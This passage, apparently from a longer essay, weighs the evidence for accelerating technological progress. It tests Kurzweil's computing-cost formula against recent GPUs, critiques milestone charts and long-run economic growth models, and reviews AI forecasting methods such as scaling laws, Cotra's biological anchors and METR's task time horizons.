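Some of these gains cannot be repeated. A calculation on 8-bit numbers needs far less circuitry than one on 32-bit numbers, and neural networks tolerate the loss of accuracy. But a designer can go from 32 bits to 16, 8 and 4 only once, and there is little room to go lower. When a chart compares 32-bit calculations in 2012 with 4-bit calculations in 2024, part of the growth it shows comes from the change of unit.

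In *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), written for the research group Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn, Lennart Heim and Gökçe Aydos avoided this by comparing 47 chips released between 2010 and 2023 at the same precision. The number of 32-bit calculations per second per dollar doubled every 2.1 years for chips used for machine learning and every 2.5 years for graphics processors generally. Switching to 8-bit numbers gave a one-time gain of about 13-fold on average.

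### Kurzweil's formula against the chips

A fair test of Kurzweil's 2002 formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys has to use the same kind of calculation and adjust for inflation. The machines on which he based the formula mostly worked with numbers of about 32 bits, and $1,000 in 2002 had the buying power of about $1,770 in January 2025.

That month Nvidia released the RTX 5090, a graphics card with a list price of $1,999 that performs about 105 trillion 32-bit calculations per second, or 9 × 10¹³ per $1,000 in 2002 money. This figure favors the formula, since it excludes the cost of the rest of the computer and many shops charged more than the list price. Some cheaper cards performed more calculations per dollar, but less than twice as many.

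| $1,000 in 2002 money, January 2025 | Calculations per second | Shortfall | Year the formula reaches this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula | 5 × 10¹⁶ | – | 2025 |
| RTX 5090, 4-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ | 34-fold | 2020 |
| RTX 5090, 8-bit | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 70-fold | 2019 |
| RTX 5090, 32-bit | 9 × 10¹³ | 540-fold | 2016 |

Kurzweil could defend using the 8-bit row for comparisons with the brain, because the brain's connections are not very precise. The hardware was between five and six years behind his formula on that measure, and between eight and nine years behind on a like-for-like measure.

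The gap is widening. For December 2026 the formula gives about 2 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If price-performance has kept doubling every 2.1 years since the RTX 5090 appeared, $1,000 in 2002 money now buys about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ at 32 bits, roughly 1,300 times less. Even that pace may be too optimistic. Nvidia's top card of 2020, the RTX 3090, cost $1,499 and performed about 36 trillion calculations per second, so after inflation, price-performance doubled about every three years between that card and the RTX 5090. Measured from the cheaper RTX 3080 of the same year, it doubled about every seven years, which again supports Tuomi's point that the result depends on the choice of chips.

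The long-run average is more favourable to Kurzweil. From the formula's value for 2000, price-performance at 32 bits rose about 37,000-fold in 25 years, doubling every 20 months. That growth spanned a financial crisis, a pandemic and the end of Dennard scaling, and anyone who had expected computing to stall in 2005 would have been badly wrong.

The predicted acceleration did not happen. According to the formula, the doubling time should have shrunk from 14 months in 2000 to 10.5 in 2026, but it lengthened to two years or more. If it had stayed at 14 months, $1,000 would have bought about 50 times as much computing in January 2025 as it did. The forecasts for the 2040s, when Kurzweil expected the singularity, relied most heavily on a shrinking doubling time.

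## Does progress as a whole accelerate? The long-run evidence

Kurzweil meant the law of accelerating returns to cover all of evolution, from the first cells to the web, and computing is only the best-measured part. To test the wider claim, futurists have listed major events and measured the gaps between them, and economists have used estimates of world population and output going back thousands of years.

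### The countdown chart

The chart "Countdown to Singularity" in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) plots key events by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took to follow. By his dates, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten, and the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil chose the events himself but argued that the line did not depend on his choice, because fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan showed the same pattern.

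The fifteen lists are weaker evidence than they sound. Kurzweil took them from Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, and *The Singularity Myth* (Modis 2006) describes their defects. Only Sagan's list covers the whole period with dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied another without dates, and Modis added them himself. A third was Modis's own guesswork, influenced by the other lists, and some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online. The fifteenth list was an average of thirteen of the others.

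Even independent lists would share a bias, because all their compilers look back from the present. To fit billions of years into one list, a writer has to space older events further apart. Suppose the writer picks one event for each power of ten, at 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, each nine-tenths of the time from the earlier event to the present. On Kurzweil's axes these gaps form a straight line, whatever the events are. *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, proves the general case and explains why people choose events this way. Someone living in 1600 would have found as many world-changing events in the previous hundred years as we find in the twentieth century, but we sum them up as "the Reformation".

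Critics also questioned the choice of events on the chart. World of Weird Things' *Ray Kurzweil’s exponential mythology* (2009) lists missing events, including aeroplanes, nuclear weapons and spaceflight. The biologist PZ Myers objected to the early milestones, which are branches of the family tree that lead to humans. A chart of the branches that lead to cows would look much the same for the first few billion years.

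Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at the Russian Academy of Sciences, accepted the data but found that Kurzweil had misread the curve. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, turned the gaps into a rate, the number of major events per year, and fitted the equation

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − year).

This curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2029, whereas Kurzweil had called the growth exponential. On this curve, the time left before 2029 roughly halves from each event to the next. The fit is nearly perfect (R² = 0.999), and a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives a date of 2027.

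The fit is less impressive than it looks. Korotayev's equation raises the time remaining to the power 1.003, and a compiler who spaces events evenly on a logarithmic timeline produces a power of exactly 1. Such a compiler also produces a date close to the year of writing, because the events always crowd towards the present. Korotayev himself thinks the date more probably marks an inflection point than the start of a runaway, and that development will slow after it, as population growth did in the 1960s. *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (Korotayev, 2024) describes development as slowing for the first few billion years after the Big Bang, so the pattern may not go back to the beginning either.

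In September 2005 the journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line, which stopped about thirty years earlier, to the previous month. The extended line implied that paradigm-breaking inventions should be arriving about once a week. Kurzweil answered by email that extending a line on such a chart is invalid, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show the future. He said that the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past. This is correct, but it means that nobody can use the "Countdown to Singularity" chart to forecast a singularity.

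He preferred another chart, which showed how quickly people had adopted communication technologies, from the telephone to the mobile phone, plotted against ordinary calendar years. But newer technologies often spread faster because they use infrastructure built for older ones. Most early users of the web reached it over telephone lines that had taken decades to build.

### Modis and the peak that moved

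Modis had collected the lists to find out whether the acceleration would last. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, grouped 302 dates into 28 milestones and assumed that all 28 were equally important. He defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is therefore

ΔC = I / ΔT,

where I is the same for every milestone and ΔT is the gap that follows it. When a gap is half as long as the one before, the milestone counts as adding twice as much. The formula turns a list of dates into a growth curve, but the curve contains no information beyond the dates.

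He then fitted two curves to ΔC, an exponential and the bell-shaped rate of growth of a logistic curve. The bell fitted slightly better, with a confidence level of 70 per cent against 30 for the exponential. It peaked around 1990, so he concluded that change had already reached its maximum speed. Because a logistic curve is symmetrical, he also inferred that the universe was about halfway through its life, with some 15 billion years to go. A list of milestones that ends with the internet is weak evidence for such broad conclusions. The same milestones could equally be leading up to a singularity, as *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* also points out.

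The two curves made different forecasts, so this is one of the few tests of the events data set up in advance. The exponential curve predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, then at ever shorter intervals until the last, by about 2026. The logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033 or 2038, depending on whether the count starts from 1995 or 2000. In an update, Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, reported that none of the exponential curve's three milestones had appeared and predicted the next for 2033.

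Modis (2025) counted AI as the new milestone in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) dates that milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than the logistic forecast and fifteen years later than the exponential one. The logistic forecast was closer, but Modis both made the forecast and judged the result. His 2026 milestone combines AI with big data and social media, which were both widespread before 2020, when he reported that no new milestone had occurred. Dating the milestone by social media could have put it in 2008, in line with the exponential forecast.

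His estimate of the peak has also moved, from 1990 to about 2015. The 2026 fit uses 14 milestones since the domestication of fire and places the peak between the internet and AI. The last four gaps between milestones in his latest table are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, so they have not started to lengthen. He expects the next milestone around 2050, after a gap about as long as the last one, so the slowdown he describes is still a forecast.

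### Inventions per head

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval weapons laboratory, concluded from counts of inventions that the rate of innovation had peaked in 1873 (Huebner, 2005, *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*). He estimated that humanity had already reached 85 per cent of the economic limit of technology and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. He compared a list of 7,200 significant innovations since the Dark Ages with world population. He also used American patents per head, which peaked in 1915, fell by half by 1985 and recovered to three-quarters of the peak by 1999 (both series reported in Reason, 2005).

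Much of Huebner's result depends on dividing by population. The patent rate per person in 1999 was three-quarters of the 1915 rate, but the population of the United States had nearly tripled, so the total number of patents had about doubled. The economist Tyler Cowen (2019) makes the same distinction for science generally, where many measures of progress per person have slowed but some measures of total progress have not. Kurzweil's law concerns total progress, while Huebner's count is a better guide to whether inventing is getting harder.

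The patent series no longer supports Huebner. In 2019 the American patent office granted about 167,000 patents to inventors in the United States, or one for every 2,000 residents, which is more per head than in 1915. This doesn't prove that inventiveness has recovered, because changes in patent law affect what people can patent, as the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* warns. The paper also reports that Huebner's index correlates closely (0.865) with figures from Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment*. But Murray also compiled his figures from reference books, and historians take time to decide which recent inventions matter. This delay leads to undercounting in recent decades, whereas compilers of milestone lists tend to overcount them.

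The futurist John Smart had another answer to Huebner, arguing that innovation was slipping out of human view (Adler 2005, *Entering a dark age of innovation*). That may be true of the software inside a car, for instance, but if uncounted inventions can always offset a fall in counted ones, no count could ever show a slowdown.

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann relied on experience instead of counting, and compared his life with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, most vaccines, nuclear power and the computer. Child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent in her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the contraceptive pill and the growth of information technology. He accepted that Moore's Law had worked for chips, partly because the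 industry spent heavily to keep it true, but he objected to applying its curve to medicine and the study of the brain.

Nordmann's comparison is also selective, and some of his examples were poorly chosen. He wrote that deaths from cancer and stroke continued practically unabated, but age-adjusted death rates from stroke in the United States had fallen by more than half during his lifetime. He also mocked the extrapolation that brain–computer links, which had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, would match the speed of speech by 2020. In 2023 a Stanford team used electrodes in the brain of a woman who could no longer speak clearly to decode 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. The extrapolation was therefore too fast, but the obstacle he named, the great concentration needed to send each bit, proved less serious than he thought.

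Better evidence supports his main claim that most fields have not sped up. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon measured how much American output grew beyond what additional work and machinery could explain. This residual growth, the usual measure of technical progress in an economy, averaged about 1.9 per cent a year between 1920 and 1970 and about a third of that between 1970 and 2014, the period of the personal computer and the web.

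### More people, more ideas

The 2006 post on lists argued that some of the apparent acceleration was real and came from population growth, since more people have more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer had modeled this idea mathematically in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993).

Kremer's simplest model begins with farming on a fixed amount of land. Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Output per person is therefore A·p^(α−1). Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows until output per person falls to subsistence, ȳ. Solving for p gives

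p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α)).

If α is two-thirds, doubling the level of technology lets the land support eight times as many people, all as poor as before. The other assumption concerns invention. Each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

A′/A = g·p.

Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, its growth rate is also proportional to its size:

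p′/p = (g/(1−α))·p.

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth, the same kind of curve that von Foerster's group had fitted in 1960, but with invention as the cause. If the model is right, dividing the growth rate by the population should always give the same number. The table shows this ratio for the estimates Kremer used, with United Nations figures for recent years.

| Year | Population (billions) | Growth per year afterwards | Growth per billion people |
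|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 0.004 | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| AD 1 | 0.17 | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 0.43 | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1800 | 0.90 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.6 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 2000 | 6.1 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 2026 | 8.3 | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Until 1960 the population rose about 750-fold while the last column stayed between 0.3 and 1.1, which is remarkable for so simple a model. The model fails after 1960, as Kremer expected. In a fuller version, people have fewer children once they become rich enough.

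Kremer also tested his theory by comparing separate regions, which partly answers Popper's complaint that history offers only one case. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from Eurasia and Africa. If more people produce more ideas, the largest region should have advanced furthest by 1500, before Europeans reconnected them. Kremer found about 4.9 people per square kilometre in Eurasia and Africa, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania's density was about the same as Australia's or a little higher, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The ranking is close to what he predicted, but five regions are a small sample, and they differed in climate and in the plants and animals available to domesticate.

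In *The false calm before steam the index*, the economist Brad DeLong uses similar reasoning to measure technology, multiplying world income per head by the square root of population. When income per head stays at subsistence, a larger population is evidence of better methods. Once income starts to rise, both income and population reflect better methods.

But the second half of Kremer's model, the link from people to ideas, should still have worked after 1960. World population has almost tripled since then, and a far larger share of people have an education, so technology should have been improving at least three times as fast as in 1960. By Gordon's measure, American technology instead improved more slowly. Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, notes that there will be fewer potential innovators in the future, that education in rich countries is growing more slowly, and that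 each researcher appears to produce less innovation as the research workforce ages.

### Two readings of economic history

Robin Hanson thought a series of steady growth rates described the past better than one accelerating curve. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted two million years of estimated world output with three periods of exponential growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth in each new period was more than a hundred times as fast as in the one before. Another speedup of similar size would make the world economy double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson wrote that the pattern weakly suggested such a change within the next century.

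The forecast has only weak support, since it rests on two earlier changes, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry. The growth rate it uses for industry, more than 11 per cent a year, is also one that Hanson's fitted curve was still approaching. World growth averaged a little over 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen to around 3 per cent.

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single equation like X′ = gX^φ to world output since 10,000 BC. In his version, each period's growth depends partly on the size of the economy and partly on random shocks. The shocks have lasting effects, so a good century raises the starting point for the next, and the model produces a range of possible futures. Roodman estimated φ at about 1.55, well above the boundary of 1, and the median path reached infinity in 2047.

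For a curve of this kind, the time left before infinity is

T = 1 / ((φ − 1) × growth rate).

Growth needed to be about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 to fit a date of 2047, 28 years later. It was just under 3 per cent. By 2026, with 21 years left, the median path requires almost 9 per cent, but the International Monetary Fund's October 2025 forecast for that year was 3.1 per cent. If growth stays at 3 per cent, the formula will always put the date about 60 years away.

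Roodman knew that growth since about 1970 had been slower than his model predicted. He did not expect output to become infinite, because the model leaves out natural resources, among other things. He took the result as a sign that the world economy was less stable over the long run than its recent steadiness suggested, and thought it might collapse as well as explode.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Oxford researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the population figures such fits depend on are little more than guesses for most of the period before 1500, and that the evidence for smooth acceleration across those millennia is weak. Without those figures, the record looks like slow growth followed by one great change, the Industrial Revolution, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Kremer's.

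The historical estimates of world population collected by the US Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC, from 170 to 400 million for AD 1, and from 425 to 540 million for 1500. If the true figures were 10, 170 and 540 million, average growth almost tripled, from 0.028 per cent a year before AD 1 to 0.077 per cent afterwards, but if they were 1, 400 and 425 million, it fell to a fifteenth, from 0.06 to 0.004 per cent. Both histories fit the published ranges, but only the first is hyperbolic.

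Garfinkel's criticism weakens the case for a smooth hyperbola but not the case for acceleration. On any estimate, the world economy grew far faster after 1800 than before, and nobody could have predicted the change by extrapolating from the figures for 1700. This supports a modest version of Hanson's conclusion, that two centuries of steady growth do not rule out another jump, but neither this version nor Hanson's own can be used to date one.

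### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the economists' findings to argue against the expectation of runaway machine intelligence. He argues that a claim of sustained accelerating growth needs strong evidence, and that the usual evidence points the other way because good ideas become harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, which leaves the harder ones for later.

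Chips needed ever more researchers to keep doubling, and new drugs have needed ever more money. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. Bloom and colleagues, who produced the chip figures, estimated that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, so that each unit of effort produced about one forty-first as much growth. Thorstad adds that some steps in any process are hard to improve and limit the gains from improving the others, and that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance.

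Jason Crawford, in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"*, replies that while some areas of innovation slow down, people keep discovering new ones. Rapid improvement in steam engines ended before electronics began. This is a good objection to measuring progress in a single field, but a weaker one to figures for the whole economy, which already include the contribution of every new field.

A better reply to Thorstad is that the number of researchers can grow as well. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy implies that each time technology doubles, sustaining the same percentage growth takes roughly eight times as much research effort. Growth therefore speeds up if each doubling also brings in more than eight times as many researchers, and slows down if it brings in fewer. In Kremer's model with α at two-thirds, doubling technology fed exactly eight times as many people,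 which would put the farming world close to this threshold. Rich countries today are far below it, since higher incomes no longer lead to larger families.

Machines could change this, because a company can copy a program that does research as fast as it can pay for computers to run it. It is an empirical question whether each improvement would then add enough research to outpace the rising difficulty. AI systems have already begun to speed up AI research, but the ratio for that field may differ from the ratio for medicine or farming. Thorstad's evidence is a good reason not to assume an explosion, but it doesn't show that one is impossible, because it comes entirely from research done by people.

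### Testing for an economic singularity

Nordhaus, whose history of computing supported Kurzweil's claims about price-performance, asked what an approaching singularity would look like in the national accounts. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he argues that the answer depends on how readily, as computing gets cheaper, buyers and firms substitute it for other things.

Suppose information goods take 5 per cent of spending and their price falls tenfold relative to everything else. If people substitute readily (an elasticity of 1.5), the share rises to about 14 per cent, and the fastest-improving sector makes up more of the economy. If they substitute less readily (an elasticity of 0.5), the share falls to under 2 per cent, and the economy depends increasingly on whatever improves slowly, such as nursing or housing. Similar reasoning applies to production. If computers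 can replace workers easily, firms will use more and more of them, capital owners' share of income will rise towards 100 per cent, and growth will accelerate.

Nordhaus turned this into a series of tests on American data. He checked, for example, whether productivity growth was rising, whether capital was growing faster than output, and whether capital's share of income was increasing. Most of the tests were negative. Some indicators, including capital's share, were moving in the predicted direction, but so slowly that extending their trends put the singularity roughly a century or more away. His approach is much better than listing milestones, because he chose the measures from theory and any of the tests could have failed. Like all extrapolation, though, it assumes that past patterns will continue, and more capable AI might change the ease of substitution.

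The record since then has not changed the picture much. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year between 1948 and 1973, 1.5 per cent until the mid-1990s, nearly 3 per cent over the next decade, and about 1.5 per cent between 2005 and 2019. From 2019 to 2025 it grew by roughly 2 per cent a year, faster than in the 2010s but slower than in the post-war boom.

Spending on AI can raise output before AI makes anyone more productive. Building a data centre adds to output while the work lasts, even if the finished building turns out to be useless. A singularity of the kind Nordhaus tested for would have to come from productivity, which is subject to the delay More described between inventing a technology and using it. American factories began to install electric motors in the 1890s, but their productivity rose sharply only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt the factories around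 the motors.

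## Trend lines in AI progress, 2020–2026

Nordhaus looked for an approaching singularity in the national accounts, but since about 2020 most forecasters have looked for it in AI systems themselves. Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil could chart the cost of computing, but they had to assume that somebody would learn to turn cheap computing into intelligence. Researchers then found that neural networks trained on text improved in a regular way as they used more computation, so forecasters could plot the performance of AI systems as well as the cost of computing.

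### Laws over inputs and laws over time

A language model learns by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gave the word that actually came next a probability p, the loss for that word is −log p, and researchers average this over a large body of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes. They found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they spent more computation, C, on training:

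loss = k × C^(−0.05), where k is a constant.

Ten times as much computation reduces the loss by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). The loss also followed similar curves as model size and the amount of training text increased. Companies could therefore estimate how good an expensive model would be before paying to train it.

The curve held only for a given way of training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the models of the time were too large for the amount of text used to train them. A smaller model trained on more text reached a lower loss with the same computation.

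A scaling law relates results to inputs, not to time, so a forecaster who wants a date must also estimate how fast C, the computation used in training, will grow. That growth depends mostly on spending. Epoch AI estimates that the computation in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At 4.5-fold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 18 months. With fixed budgets and chips whose price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, the same increase would have taken about seven years.

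A law over time has the form "capability doubles every so many months". It predicts a date for any chosen threshold, but only because the trend already includes growth in spending. Moore's Law is also a law over time, whereas Wright's law relates cost to cumulative production. The two look alike as long as spending grows steadily.

Spending has grown because sales have. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, about tenfold, so the total speeds up as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. If one company starts with sales of 100 and triples them yearly, while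 another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their combined sales grow 3.6-fold in the first year, 4.8-fold in the second and 6.7-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. A total can therefore grow faster than exponentially for a few years without any feedback.

Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a model can do, because after pretraining, the first stage of training, companies train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that progress in pretraining is the key to understanding advances in AI, and published his company's losses. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, responded with Anthropic's own curve. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported figures from Kaplan's article, some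 of which appear below. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, show a similar gap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov compared open-weight models at equal pretraining loss and estimated that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models. The scaling law can therefore hold exactly and still leave much of the growth in capability unexplained.

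### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, made the most elaborate attempt to forecast a date from scaling. Her 2020 draft report used what she called biological anchors. She asked when somebody could afford to train a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whereas Moravec had asked when a cheap computer could run as many calculations as a brain.

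She estimated how much computation such training would take with the methods of 2020, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend. The forecast date is the year in which a developer could first afford the required computation.

The biology came into the estimate of required computation. Cotra took the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person who has grown up and learned a profession has used about

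10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to anchors in between, which estimated the model's size from the brain and the training it would need from scaling laws.

Cotra assumed that computing prices would halve about every two and a half years, that better methods would halve the computation required at about the same rate, and that spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025. Together, these trends double the effective computation available to the largest run about every nine months. A tenfold error in the requirement therefore moves the forecast date by about two and a half years, much as it did for Moravec. But her lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10^17, which corresponds to about 43 years on that schedule. Her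 median date was about 2050.

Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". His main argument was that brains and computers use resources differently, so knowing how much one needs is little help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, he noted, but nobody would have predicted that thinking machines would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also mentioned the old complaint that forecasters always place AI thirty years ahead, as Cotra's median did. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered that the anchors were most useful as rough bounds. He argued that if evolution found human intelligence by blind search with 10⁴¹ operations, people who can do that much computation should be able to find it too.

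Events since then have supported part of each side's case. Using more computation did keep producing more capable models, as Moravec and Cotra expected. But the computation needed to reach a given level of ability fell much faster than Cotra assumed. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) put the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. Cotra measured her requirement by what computation could achieve with 2020 methods, so a run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 counts for more than 10²⁶ on her scale, by an amount that depends on how fast efficiency has improved.

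| Gain from better methods | A run of 10²⁶ operations in late 2026 is worth |
|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years (Cotra's assumption) | 5 × 10²⁶ operations by 2020 methods |
| Halves every 8 months | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Falls sixfold a year | 5 × 10³⁰ |

The rows differ by up to ten thousandfold after six years. The last row applies a recent estimate to the whole period, so it probably overstates progress, but even the middle row equals decades of the progress that Cotra expected from better methods. Yudkowsky was right that the required amount was the weak point of the calculation, though his argument could not produce a better date.

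In 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She now works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, and her forecasts rest on different evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some of this evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

### How METR measures the length of a task

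METR produced the trend line that has largely replaced the biological anchors. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people constantly reposting the graph and quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The graph measures tasks by how long they take a person and uses no estimate of the brain.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, almost all in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person a second or two and the longest many hours. One is to identify which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), another is to write a short program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and another is to make a program that tests trading strategies run much faster (8 hours). METR timed skilled professionals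 on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times.

Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, σ is the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half. So h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and METR calls it the 50 per cent time horizon.

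GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues extended the line and projected that models would reach a horizon of 167 hours, a month of work, in mid-2029, with most of the probability within a year on either side. They added that if the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, models could reach it in 2027 or even late 2026.

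The more recent pace turned out to be the better guide. In August 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time had been about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. By November 2026, Newsroom America reported a doubling time of four months in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*.

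Claude Mythos Preview, released in early 2026, allows a rough check on the trend. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time is about a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, which puts o3's 80 per cent horizon at about 22 minutes. A year later, that would have grown to a little over an hour if it doubled every seven months, or just under three hours if it doubled every four. Mythos Preview reached four hours, according to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

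The table starts from o3's horizon and shows when models would complete month-long tasks under three doubling times and two levels of reliability.

| Doubling time | Succeeds half the time | Succeeds 80 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | December 2028 | April 2030 |
| 135 days | September 2027 | July 2028 |
| 4 months | June 2027 | March 2028 |

These differences amount to a few years at most, which is smaller than the gap between Cotra's anchors. But the dates may not mean what they appear to mean.

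### Objections to extending the line

A 50 per cent success rate is a low standard for most work. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that on the seven-month doubling trend, models reach an 80 per cent success rate on a task 14 months after they reach 50 per cent. He suggests modelling an agent as having a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, like a radioactive atom's chance of decaying. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h), where h is the half-life. On this model, an agent that completes a one-hour task half the time completes a 19-minute task 80 per cent of the time and a task of less than a minute 99 per cent of the time. Going from 50 to 99 per cent on the same task takes about six doublings of the half-life, or two years at four months each.

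The time-horizon scale may be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, William Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly with that logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models crossed the easy range before 2025, so some of their apparent progress in that period came from the shape of the scale. This does not account for the growth since then, from under two hours to far longer tasks.

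The largest disagreement is over what the tasks leave out. METR needs tasks that a computer can mark, but real work often has no clear answer and depends on other people. Kwa and colleagues scored their own tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones, although performance on messy and tidy tasks improved at a similar rate. They also found that hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's software. A ten-hour horizon based on newcomers' times may therefore be an hour or two based on experts' times.

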